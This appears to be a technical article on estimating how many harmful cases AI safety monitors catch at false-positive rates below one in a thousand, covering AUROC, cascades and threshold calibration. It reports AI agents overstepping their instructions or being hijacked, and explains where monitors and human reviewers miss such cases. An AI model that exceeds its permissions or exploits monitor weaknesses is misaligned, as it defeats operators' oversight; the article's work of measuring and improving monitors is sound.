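# Estimating AI monitor recall at false-positive rates below one in a thousand

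## What recall at a fixed false-positive rate means, and why monitors need very low rates

A monitor is a program that examines what an AI system or its users do and raises an alarm when something looks harmful. Companies run monitors on chatbot conversations to find people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also run them on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling software tools, to find agents that attackers have hijacked or that have gone beyond their instructions. Every monitor misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones, and its operator can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches when it is set to flag a chosen share of harmless ones. Where harmful cases are very rare and harmless ones number in the millions, the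 tolerable false-positive rate can fall below one in a thousand. Recall is much harder to measure at such rates than at 5% or 10%.

### From a score to an alarm

Most monitors of language models are one of three types. The type that needs the least computation is the activation probe, a small model that takes as input the internal states (activations) of the monitored model. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A fine-tuned classifier is a separate language model trained further on labelled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built theirs by replacing the model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a classification. A prompted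 monitor is an ordinary language model with written instructions to judge the case.

Each type of monitor can give a case a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Probes and fine-tuned classifiers are built to produce scores. A prompted model may answer only yes or no, as the prompted Gemini monitors tested by Kramár and colleagues do, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. McKenzie and colleagues obtained scores from prompted models by offering two continuations, one judging the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each.

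The operator also has to decide whether to count a case as one exchange, one tool call, or a whole session with hundreds of steps. Any step in a session can set off the alarm, so *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at some step. A monitor with a very low false-positive rate per step can still have quite a high rate per session.

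Suppose now that a monitor examines 10 million cases in a day and that ten of them are harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Benign cases | 10,000 | 9,989,990 | 9,999,990 |
| All cases | 10,005 | 9,989,995 | 10,000,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, here 10,000 of 9,999,990, or 0.1%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from harmful cases, here 5 of 10,005, or about 1 in 2,000. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here one in a million.

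A monitor's operating point is the threshold in use, together with the FPR and recall it gives. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where no case raises an alarm to the corner where every case does. If the FPR can be at most 0.1%, the operator can use only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis, so the area under the whole curve is a poor guide to recall within that limit.

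A recall figure means little without the FPR, because any monitor can catch more harmful items by flagging more items overall. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors with a model's own refusals at the same FPR. It sets each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags exactly as many benign items as the model refused, then counts the harmful items that each one catches.

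### The arithmetic of rare cases

Precision follows from the other three quantities. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same relation is clearer when written as odds. The ratio of real alarms to false ones is b/(1 − b) multiplied by r/f. In the table above, r/f is 500, so a harmful case is 500 times as likely to raise an alarm as a benign one. But the odds that a case is harmful are about one to a million before any alarm, so an alarm raises them only to about one to 2,000.

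The next table repeats the calculation for two other false-positive rates, with recall held at 50%. The last column is based on the assumption that a person spends five minutes on each alarm.

| FPR | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 8,300 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 | 830 hours |
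| 0.001% | 100 | 5 | 1 in 21 | 9 hours |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator would need about a thousand full-time reviewers to find five harmful cases. At 0.1% it would need about a hundred, and at 0.001% roughly one. The bottom row is too optimistic because it holds recall at 50%, while a real monitor loses recall as its threshold rises. The operator would like to know how much recall remains at 0.001%.

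Better recall does little to make up for a high false-positive rate (FPR). If a monitor has 50% recall, raising it to 100% would only double the odds that an alarm is real, whereas cutting the FPR tenfold would improve those odds tenfold. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of alarms would be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor, and doubted that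 detectors of the time could get it low enough.

The base rate in that argument and the one in a million used here are both assumptions, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If one case in a thousand were harmful, an FPR of 0.1% with 50% recall would make a third of all alarms real, which many review teams would welcome. Volume also matters. A firm that audits 1,000 agent sessions a day gets about one false alarm a day at 0.1% and hardly needs to go lower. The argument for FPR budgets well below 0.1% applies to services with millions of users and harms that very few of them attempt.

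Published tests of monitors rarely resemble such services. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The paper then applies the precision formula to its own detectors. One, a logistic regression on tool use and other features of an agent's behaviour, had a recall of 77% and an FPR of 19%. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% did, its precision would drop to 0.004, meaning one alarm in 250 would be real.

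The formula assumes that the score distributions of harmful and benign cases stay the same when their proportions change. It also treats benign traffic as one population, which can cause large errors. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that the benchmark's makers designed to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues got a precision of 0.117 against ordinary sessions alone and 0.039 against hard negatives alone. An FPR therefore applies only to a particular mix of benign traffic, and it will differ between an operator whose users are mostly security engineers and one whose users are mostly students.

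### Blocking a case or queueing it for review

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the monitor is used. Some monitors block an answer or action before it takes effect, so a false alarm directly affects the user. Others send the case to a review queue, where a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and the user may never notice.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the benign ones. If the monitor checked 100 benign actions in each session and its errors were independent, a third of harmless sessions would have at least one false block. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, so the true share is likely to be lower. Anthropic accepts that 0.4% would be a serious problem if each false block ended the session. But the agent receives the reason for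 the refusal and looks for another way, so a false block normally leads to one retry. The system stops and hands over to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Reducing the disruption from each false alarm is an alternative to making false alarms rarer. It seems to be what makes a rate above 0.1% bearable here, but a chatbot user who gets a flat refusal to a harmless question has no such fallback.

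The meaning of recall also depends on when sessions are reviewed. In the setting that Abbasi and colleagues study, the detector scores each session after it ends and sends suspicious ones to an analyst. A recall of 77% there means that the analyst would see 77% of the hijacked sessions, but the money or data may be gone by then.

In exchange, a reviewing monitor can often run at a higher FPR. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They judged this recall too low for standalone use where false positives directly affect users, but thought FPRs of 20% to 40% could be acceptable if an alarm only triggers further analysis. That is reasonable when another program does the analysis, but human reviewers could not keep up, because a 20% FPR on 10 million cases a day would produce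 about two million false alarms daily.

People also stop paying attention when nearly every alarm is false. Axelsson expected a security officer in this position to learn to ignore all alarms, and recent evidence points the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers were neither trained reviewers nor working on their own code, so the exact figures may not carry over to a professional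 review team. If reviewers did behave like these testers, a monitor with 50% recall would lead to action on only about 7% of harmful cases.

Sorting the queue by suspicion score may not help much either. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from four pairings of a monitor with a benchmark. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in each pairing came from safe agent runs, and these false alarms often had scores similar to those of real ones. The false share would be much larger on live traffic with far fewer harmful cases than the benchmarks.

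### Why a first stage can afford more false alarms

Operators can ease the trade-off between recall and false alarms with a cascade, in which a first monitor that uses little compute screens every case and a slower, more accurate one checks only the cases the first flags. A first-stage flag triggers only this second check and doesn't affect the user, so operators can set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly everything harmful. For example, in the jailbreak defence described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system refuses 0.05%.

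If a case must pass both stages to raise an alarm, the cascade's FPR is the first stage's FPR multiplied by the share of its false alarms that the second stage upholds. Recall is calculated the same way from true alarms, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. According to Anthropic, the first stage of the coding-agent monitor alone flags 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of real overstepping by the agent. Adding the second stage changes these rates to 0.4% and 17%. The second stage therefore clears about 95% of the false alarms that reach it, but also dismisses about 11% of the harmful actions the first stage had caught. In the odds above, r/f rises from 11 to about 200.

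Testing the two stages separately and multiplying the results predicts such a gain only if the stages err independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing, warns that two monitors from the same model family with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. A second stage that repeats all of the first one's mistakes adds nothing. The survey recommends making the second stage meaningfully different, for example by using another provider's model or another kind of evidence. The coding-agent monitor instead gives the same model the same input at both stages and changes only the final instruction, which asks for a quick yes or no at the first stage and careful reasoning at the second. The measured gain is still large, so a difference in reasoning effort can evidently help a great deal.

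In some cascades, the FPR is a sum rather than a product of the two stages' rates. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Cases below the lower threshold are cleared, cases above the upper one raise an alarm at once, and only those in between, about 8% of the total in one configuration, go to a language model. The system's FPR is the share of benign cases that score above the upper threshold, plus the share that score in between and that the language model flags. Even a perfect language model cannot bring the total below the first share, so the upper threshold needs as much care as the threshold of a monitor working alone.

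### Three estimates from different samples

To state a monitor's recall at an FPR of, say, 0.1%, an operator has to estimate three things. The first is the threshold, which the operator chooses using the monitor's scores on a calibration set, a finite collection of benign cases kept apart from the training data. The second is the FPR that this threshold actually gives on new traffic, which will differ somewhat from the target and takes further benign cases to check. The third is recall at that threshold, which takes harmful cases to measure. These are scarce by assumption, and testers often have to stage or generate them. Neither recall nor FPR depends on the base rate, which hardly anyone knows. This gives them a large practical advantage over precision, which does depend on it.

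The samples used to measure FPR and recall can differ greatly in size and kind. Anthropic measured the FPR of its coding-agent monitor on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured recall on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, where each case changes the result by about two percentage points, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The monitor caught 83% of the real cases and 94% of the synthetic ones. Which figure counts as its recall depends on what one expects agents to do.

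Errors in the three estimates are also linked. If the calibration set happens to contain too few odd but harmless cases that score high, the operator will set the threshold too low. The monitor will then raise more false alarms than planned, and its measured recall will be higher than its recall at the intended false-positive rate.

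## Why AUROC and other averages do not show performance at very low false-positive rates

Researchers commonly summarize a monitor's quality by its AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. A monitor that gives random scores has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every harmful case above every benign one has an AUROC of 1. Even with an AUROC of 0.98, a monitor could catch anywhere from none to almost all of the harmful cases at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

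### A ranking probability that is also an area

Take one harmful case and one benign case at random. AUROC is the probability that the harmful case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ is that of the benign one. The formula contains no threshold. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that AUROC also gives no assurance about the highest benign scores, which determine the threshold when the FPR must be very low. If a tester computes AUROC over the rows of a log, a session with 200 rows also has 200 times the weight of a session with one row.

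The same number is the area under the ROC curve, which makes it an average of recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ recall(u) du

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) expresses AUROC as the expected recall when the FPR is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Only one draw in a thousand would fall at or below 0.1%.

Recall cannot exceed 1, so the part of the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 0.1% adds at most 0.001 to the AUROC. A monitor with zero recall in that range and perfect recall above it still has an AUROC of 0.999. This would happen if slightly more than one benign case in a thousand scored above every attack, as might sessions in which security engineers test their own systems. An operator who limited the false-positive rate to 0.1% would then catch no attacks.

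It is possible to work out exactly how much AUROC reveals about recall at one point. The ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises, so a monitor with AUROC A has a recall r at false-positive rate f that satisfies

1 − (1 − A)/f ≤ r ≤ A/(1 − f)

An AUROC of 0.98 guarantees recall of at least 80% at an FPR of 10%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the calculated lower limit is negative, so the same AUROC is compatible with any recall from zero to 98.1%. The lower limit at this FPR rises above zero only when AUROC exceeds 0.999.

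AUROC can also mislead developers, because a change to a monitor can raise AUROC while lowering recall at the operating point, or do the opposite. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a benign case is ranked just above a harmful one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking. A swap in the middle, where no operator with a tight false-alarm budget would set a threshold, counts as much as one at the top. Gao gives an example in which AUROC fell while the results at a 10% false-alarm budget improved.

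### Three monitors with the same AUROC

Normally distributed scores make the problem easy to calculate. Suppose benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. *Chapter 13 Binormal model*, part of an online textbook on measuring how well radiologists read images, derives two formulas for this case:

AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

recall = Φ((μ + Φ⁻¹(FPR)) / σ)

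Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Many combinations of μ and σ give the same AUROC. The table compares three monitors with the same AUROC of 0.98 but different spreads in the scores they give to harmful cases.

| | Narrow (σ = 0.5) | Equal (σ = 1) | Wide (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harmful score | 2.30 | 2.90 | 4.59 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 90% | 90% | 93% |
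| Recall at 1% FPR | 48% | 72% | 87% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 6% | 43% | 77% |
| Recall at 0.01% FPR | 0.2% | 21% | 67% |
| Recall at 0.001% FPR | 0.004% | 9% | 57% |

For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold must be 3.09. The narrow monitor's harmful scores cluster around 2.30, well above most benign scores, but that is 1.6 standard deviations of the harmful scores below the threshold, so only 6% exceed it. The wide monitor's harmful scores average 4.59, and about three quarters exceed the threshold. Its AUROC is no better than the others' because some of its harmful cases score in the middle of the benign range or below. Those cases lower its AUROC a lot, but an operator who can allow very few false positives would miss them anyway.

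The three monitors have about the same AUROC and recall at 5% FPR, but at 0.1% FPR the wide monitor catches more than ten times as many harmful cases as the narrow one.

The equal-spread monitor's recall falls as the allowed FPR decreases. In the earlier example of a service with ten harmful cases among 10 million a day, it would catch about four of the ten at an FPR of 0.1% and about one at 0.001%.

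According to the textbook, most ROC datasets fit a σ above 1, which would help monitors if it also held for their scores. It may not, because attackers who reuse a template produce similar prompts, which could well get similar scores. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a family of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) for which one detector's recall jumped from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Real scores also may not be normally distributed, especially in the extreme tail, so the table illustrates what AUROC leaves undetermined and should not be used to predict a particular monitor's recall.

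### Accuracy, F1 and Youden's J

Other common metrics use a threshold but merge the two error rates into one number. Accuracy, for example, is the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly. On the same 10 million cases, a monitor with 50% recall and an FPR of 0.1% has an accuracy of 99.9%, while one that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 99.9999%. This happens because harmful cases are so rare that accuracy almost equals one minus the FPR.

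F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, it equals

F1 = 2br / (br + b + (1 − b)f)

Because b appears in the formula, F1 depends on the share of harmful cases in the test set. A monitor with 50% recall and an FPR of 0.1% has an F1 of 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful, but about 0.001 on traffic where one case in a million is harmful. Lenient thresholds also get a higher F1 on the usual half-harmful test set. The equal-spread monitor from the table has an F1 of 0.60 there at an FPR of 0.1% and 0.92 at 5%, so a developer who tuned the threshold for F1 would end up with an FPR far above the budget.

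F1 does not count benign cases that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. For example, in *REALIS* (2026), a comparison of detectors of AI-generated images, one detector flagged 59% of the real images in the hardest set and still ranked second on a calibrated version of F1.

Youden's J is recall minus FPR. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) used J to summarise models that check a coding agent's actions against a set of rules, because J does not depend on the base rate. But J gives one percentage point of FPR the same weight as one point of recall. In the 10-million-case example, an extra point of FPR adds 100,000 false alarms a day, while an extra point of recall catches one more harmful case every ten days. The threshold that maximises J for the equal-spread monitor gives 93% recall at an FPR of 7.3%, or 730,000 false alarms a day. Readers also cannot work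 out the recall or FPR from J alone, because J is 0.499 both for 50% recall at an FPR of 0.1% and for 59.9% recall at an FPR of 10%.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a case. One model in Beno's results had 98.2% recall and an FPR of 0.83%, for a J of 97.4 points, yet it interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno computed J over single rules, and each action had to pass 23 of them. An operator would need the interruption rate, which the paper reports next to J.

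Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and one minus the FPR, equals (1 + J)/2, so it has the same weakness. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer during endoscopy, warns that when disease is rare, a system with high balanced accuracy can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

### Average precision and partial AUROC

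Many machine-learning researchers believe that the area under the precision-recall curve, also called average precision, is a better summary than AUROC when harmful cases are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for this claim and found that writers often made it without a citation or cited papers that do not argue it.

McDermott and colleagues compare the two areas using thresholds set at the score of each harmful case. AUROC is one minus the mean FPR at those thresholds. Average precision is the mean precision at the same thresholds, which amounts to dividing each FPR by the share of all cases that would raise an alarm there. High thresholds produce few alarms, so average precision gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. That is closer to what a monitor's operator wants, and McDermott and colleagues accept such a weighting when avoiding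 false positives is a priority and fairness between groups is not a concern. They object to justifying it by class imbalance alone. They also proved that, when one group has far fewer positive cases than another, the correction that most improves average precision tends to be in the group with more. A team that selected monitors by average precision might therefore neglect a user population in which misuse is rare.

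Average precision does not give recall at a chosen FPR. For the equal-spread monitor, 57% of the thresholds in the average have an FPR above 0.1%. Average precision also depends heavily on the base rate. This monitor's is about 0.98 on a balanced test set and below 0.01 when one case in a million is harmful. Even random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so a test set made up mostly of attacks raises every detector's average precision. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested detectors on 109 adversarial prompts and 40 benign ones, a mix on which random scores would get about 0.73. One detector had an average precision of 0.95 but zero recall at an FPR of 1%. With 40 benign prompts, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%, so the zero recall shows only that at least one benign prompt outscored every attack.

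Partial AUROC is the area under the curve up to some maximum FPR. Dividing it by that maximum gives the average recall within the range. For the equal-spread monitor and a maximum of 0.1%, the average is about 33%, compared with a recall of 43% at 0.1% itself. The average cannot exceed recall at the upper end of the range, so it is a cautious estimate of that recall. The choice of maximum matters a great deal, because with a maximum of 1%, nine tenths of the range lies above 0.1%.

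*LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on attacks against the privacy of training data, argues that partial AUROC is more stable than recall at a single low FPR. This is plausible when a fair number of benign scores fall within the FPR range that partial AUROC covers. But with 1,000 benign cases and a maximum FPR of 0.1%, only one does, so partial AUROC depends on the same one or two scores as recall at 0.1% FPR.

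| Metric | What it averages or combines | Depends on the test set's base rate? | Gives recall at a chosen FPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions on all cases, at one threshold | Yes | No |
| F1 | Precision and recall, at one threshold | Yes | Only together with the FPR and base rate |
| Youden's J | Recall minus FPR, at one threshold | No | Only together with the FPR |
| AUROC | Recall over every FPR from 0 to 100% | No | No |
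| Average precision | Precision over thresholds set at each harmful score | Yes | No |
| Partial AUROC | Recall over FPRs up to a maximum | No | A lower bound at the maximum |
| Recall at fixed FPR | Nothing | No | Yes |

### How security research moved to recall at low FPR

Designers of spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors worked with low false-positive rates long before language models existed. Researchers studying membership inference started doing so later. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Learning this can itself breach privacy if the data are, say, medical records. Most papers on these attacks reported balanced accuracy or AUROC until Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that both measure the wrong thing.

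"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks that try to tell whether a user's data was used to train a model. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. The two have the same balanced accuracy, even though A fully exposes some people and B is practically useless. A's AUROC is also barely above one half.

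They tested an existing attack that labels an image as training data when the model's error on it is low. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 images and held back another 25,000 for comparison. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of images it was most confident were training data, it was right only 48% of the time. Its recall was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Its success came from recognising images that were not in the training data, which it did very well. Another attack had a balanced accuracy of only 53.5% but did better at low FPRs.

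Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale, so that false-positive rates from 0.001% to 0.1% take up as much room as rates from 1% to 100%. They suggested recall at a fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as a one-number summary. They preferred this to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown.

This reasoning applies only partly to monitors. An attacker can succeed by exposing one user in a thousand, but a monitor that catches only one attack in a thousand has failed, however reliable its alarms are. Monitors need low FPRs because users and reviewers can tolerate only so many false alarms. This is also a reason to measure recall at a low FPR, but an operator needs that recall to be high as well.

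*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a growing consensus for reporting recall at low FPR in membership inference research. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, also uses recall at 1% FPR as its main metric, because a false alarm can mean a false accusation against a writer. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend the same 1% level for jailbreak detectors. Recall at 1% FPR is a much better measure than AUROC, but a large service may need a much lower FPR. The narrow monitor in the table catches 48% of harmful cases at 1% FPR and 6% at 0.1%.

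### What AUROC is good for

McDermott and colleagues distinguish comparing models in general from choosing one for a known use. In a general comparison, nobody has yet set a threshold or decided how much each kind of error matters, so there is no reason to value one correction in the ranking over another, and AUROC is a reasonable choice. Much of monitor development is like this. For example, a team may want to compare probes from thirty layers of a model using a few hundred labelled cases, before anyone has decided how many alarms reviewers can handle. AUROC can also rule out monitors, because recall at 0.1% FPR can be at most slightly higher than AUROC. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.7 cannot catch more than about 70% of harmful cases at that FPR.

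*Chapter 10 Modeling the Binary Task*, from the same online textbook, describes a 1996 study in which 108 radiologists read the same 79 mammograms. Their recall ranged from 47% to 100%, but their AUROCs ranged only from 0.74 to 0.95. Much of the spread in recall arose because some radiologists called cases suspicious more readily than others. AUROC removes that difference, but so would comparing the radiologists' recall at the same FPR. The study is therefore a good argument against comparing recall at unmatched thresholds, but a much weaker one for preferring AUROC to recall at a fixed FPR.

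The best argument for AUROC is that testers can estimate it from small samples, since every pair of one harmful and one benign case contributes. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful and 1,000 benign cases with scores like those of the equal-spread monitor. The standard error of AUROC is then about 0.006, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.97 and 0.99. To estimate recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the tester must set the threshold near the highest one or two benign scores, which vary a lot from sample to sample. The standard error of recall is ten percentage points or more, and the estimate could easily be 25% or 65% when the true recall is 43%.

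AUROC seems more precise than it is partly because small differences in it can correspond to large differences in recall at low false-positive rates. Even if the tester knew that both sets of scores were normal with equal spread, an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99 would correspond to a recall of anywhere from 33% to 58% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Without that knowledge, the tester can infer almost nothing about recall at that rate from AUROC.

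The noisy recall estimate seems more useful than AUROC to an operator about to deploy a monitor. An error of ten percentage points is much smaller than the gap between 6% and 77%, so even this modest test would distinguish the narrow monitor from the wide one. More benign data would reduce the error, but all three monitors would still have an AUROC of 0.98 even with unlimited data.

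## How much benign traffic it takes to set a threshold

A threshold set on a finite calibration set has a true FPR somewhat above or below the target. The operator can bound this error without knowing the shape of the score distribution, as long as the sampled cases are independent and come from the same traffic the monitor will run on. For a budget of 0.1%, this bound requires at least about 3,000 benign cases. A set several times larger preserves more recall, and the operator needs even more cases if many come from the same users.

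### The rule of three

Suppose a tester fixes a threshold in advance, runs the monitor on n independent benign cases and sees no alarms. If the true FPR is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The tester can reject any p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper bound on the FPR:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Solving for n gives the smallest sample that can certify a budget α:

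n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to run it on 2,995 benign cases and see no alarms. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 29,956 cases, and below 0.001% takes 299,572. If the tester sees even one alarm, these samples are too small.

Greater confidence requires fairly few additional benign cases. Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. The minimum for a 0.1% budget therefore rises from 2,995 cases to 4,603 or 6,905. The higher confidence is useful when an operator wants to certify several monitors on the same benign cases. If each of twenty monitors has a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, an average of one will exceed it. Certifying each at 99.75% confidence takes 5,989 cases and keeps the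 chance that any monitor exceeds the budget below 5%.

Many tests of safety tools are much smaller than this. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. In three of the six categories, it flagged none of the harmless English messages, but there were fewer than 120 per category. Tuzhykov's 95% interval for the FPR in those categories extends to 3.2%. If 1% of messages were harmful, the observed rates would imply that every alarm is real (100% precision), but Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound on precision is only about 20%.

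Zero false alarms in a few hundred benign cases is also weak evidence for one low false-positive rate over another. Kaur works this out for tests of whether a model produces harmful output, and the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Zero events in 520 trials are only 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

### Certifying a threshold chosen from the data

Operators usually set the threshold after looking at the benign scores, placing it near the highest ones. Using the same cases to choose a threshold and to estimate its FPR normally makes the estimate too low, but here the effect can be calculated exactly.

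The threshold is the r-th highest of the m benign calibration scores, and only scores above it raise an alarm. If no two scores are equal, r − 1 of the calibration cases raise an alarm.

Now replace each case's score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. A case that 0.2% of benign traffic outscores gets the value 0.002. For a random benign case, this value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. For the case that sets the threshold, the value is the monitor's true FPR, because the traffic that outscores this case is exactly the traffic that raises alarms. The true FPR is therefore the r-th smallest of m numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which has a known distribution:

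true FPR ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1), with mean r/(m + 1)

The true FPR exceeds a budget α when fewer than r of the m calibration cases come from the highest-scoring share α of benign traffic. The chance of that is a binomial sum:

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), for j from 0 to r − 1

The operator takes the largest r for which this chance is at most 5%. Equivalently, this is the largest r for which the 95% quantile of the Beta distribution is within the budget. With r = 1, the sum reduces to (1 − α)^m, which gives the rule of three again. If even r = 1 fails, the calibration set is too small to support any threshold at that budget. Gao, who applies this method to activation probes, then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor raises no alarms. This happened in one experiment with only 23 calibration cases.

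If an operator calibrates on 10,000 benign cases with a false-positive budget of 0.1%, allowing ten alarms in the set leaves a 58% chance that the true FPR exceeds the budget. Setting the threshold at the sixth-highest score (r = 6) allows five alarms and lowers the chance to 6.7%. The fifth-highest score (r = 5) allows four and lowers it to 2.9%, so the operator should use that one.

The general method for classifiers comes from Tong, Feng and Li's *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a set limit while making the other as rare as possible. Tong, Feng and Li simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the sampled benign cases raised an alarm. The true alarm rate on benign cases was within that limit for only about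 half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. The order-statistic method kept the true rate within the limit at least 95% of the time.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which covers content moderation and agent safety, applies the same minimum sample size when it tests candidate thresholds in order. Testing stops at the first failure, so the paper first drops any candidate with too few calibration cases to pass even with no errors.

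At low false-positive rates, exact calculation requires far fewer benign cases than a general-purpose bound. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a possible calibration procedure based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the sampling error at every threshold at once. For m cases and a failure chance δ, it adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the false-positive rate. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, more than ten times the 0.1% target. Certifying 0.1% this way takes at least 1.8 million cases, compared with 2,995 for the exact method. The inequality is loose here because it applies the same margin in the tail as in the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is much larger.

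When there are too few benign cases for the exact method, an operator can assume a shape for the score distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the class whose errors matter most. The exact method needs at least 59 to limit those errors to 5%. They derived a threshold by assuming the data are normally distributed, which removes this minimum. At a 0.1% limit, that threshold would depend on the assumption being right far out in the tail.

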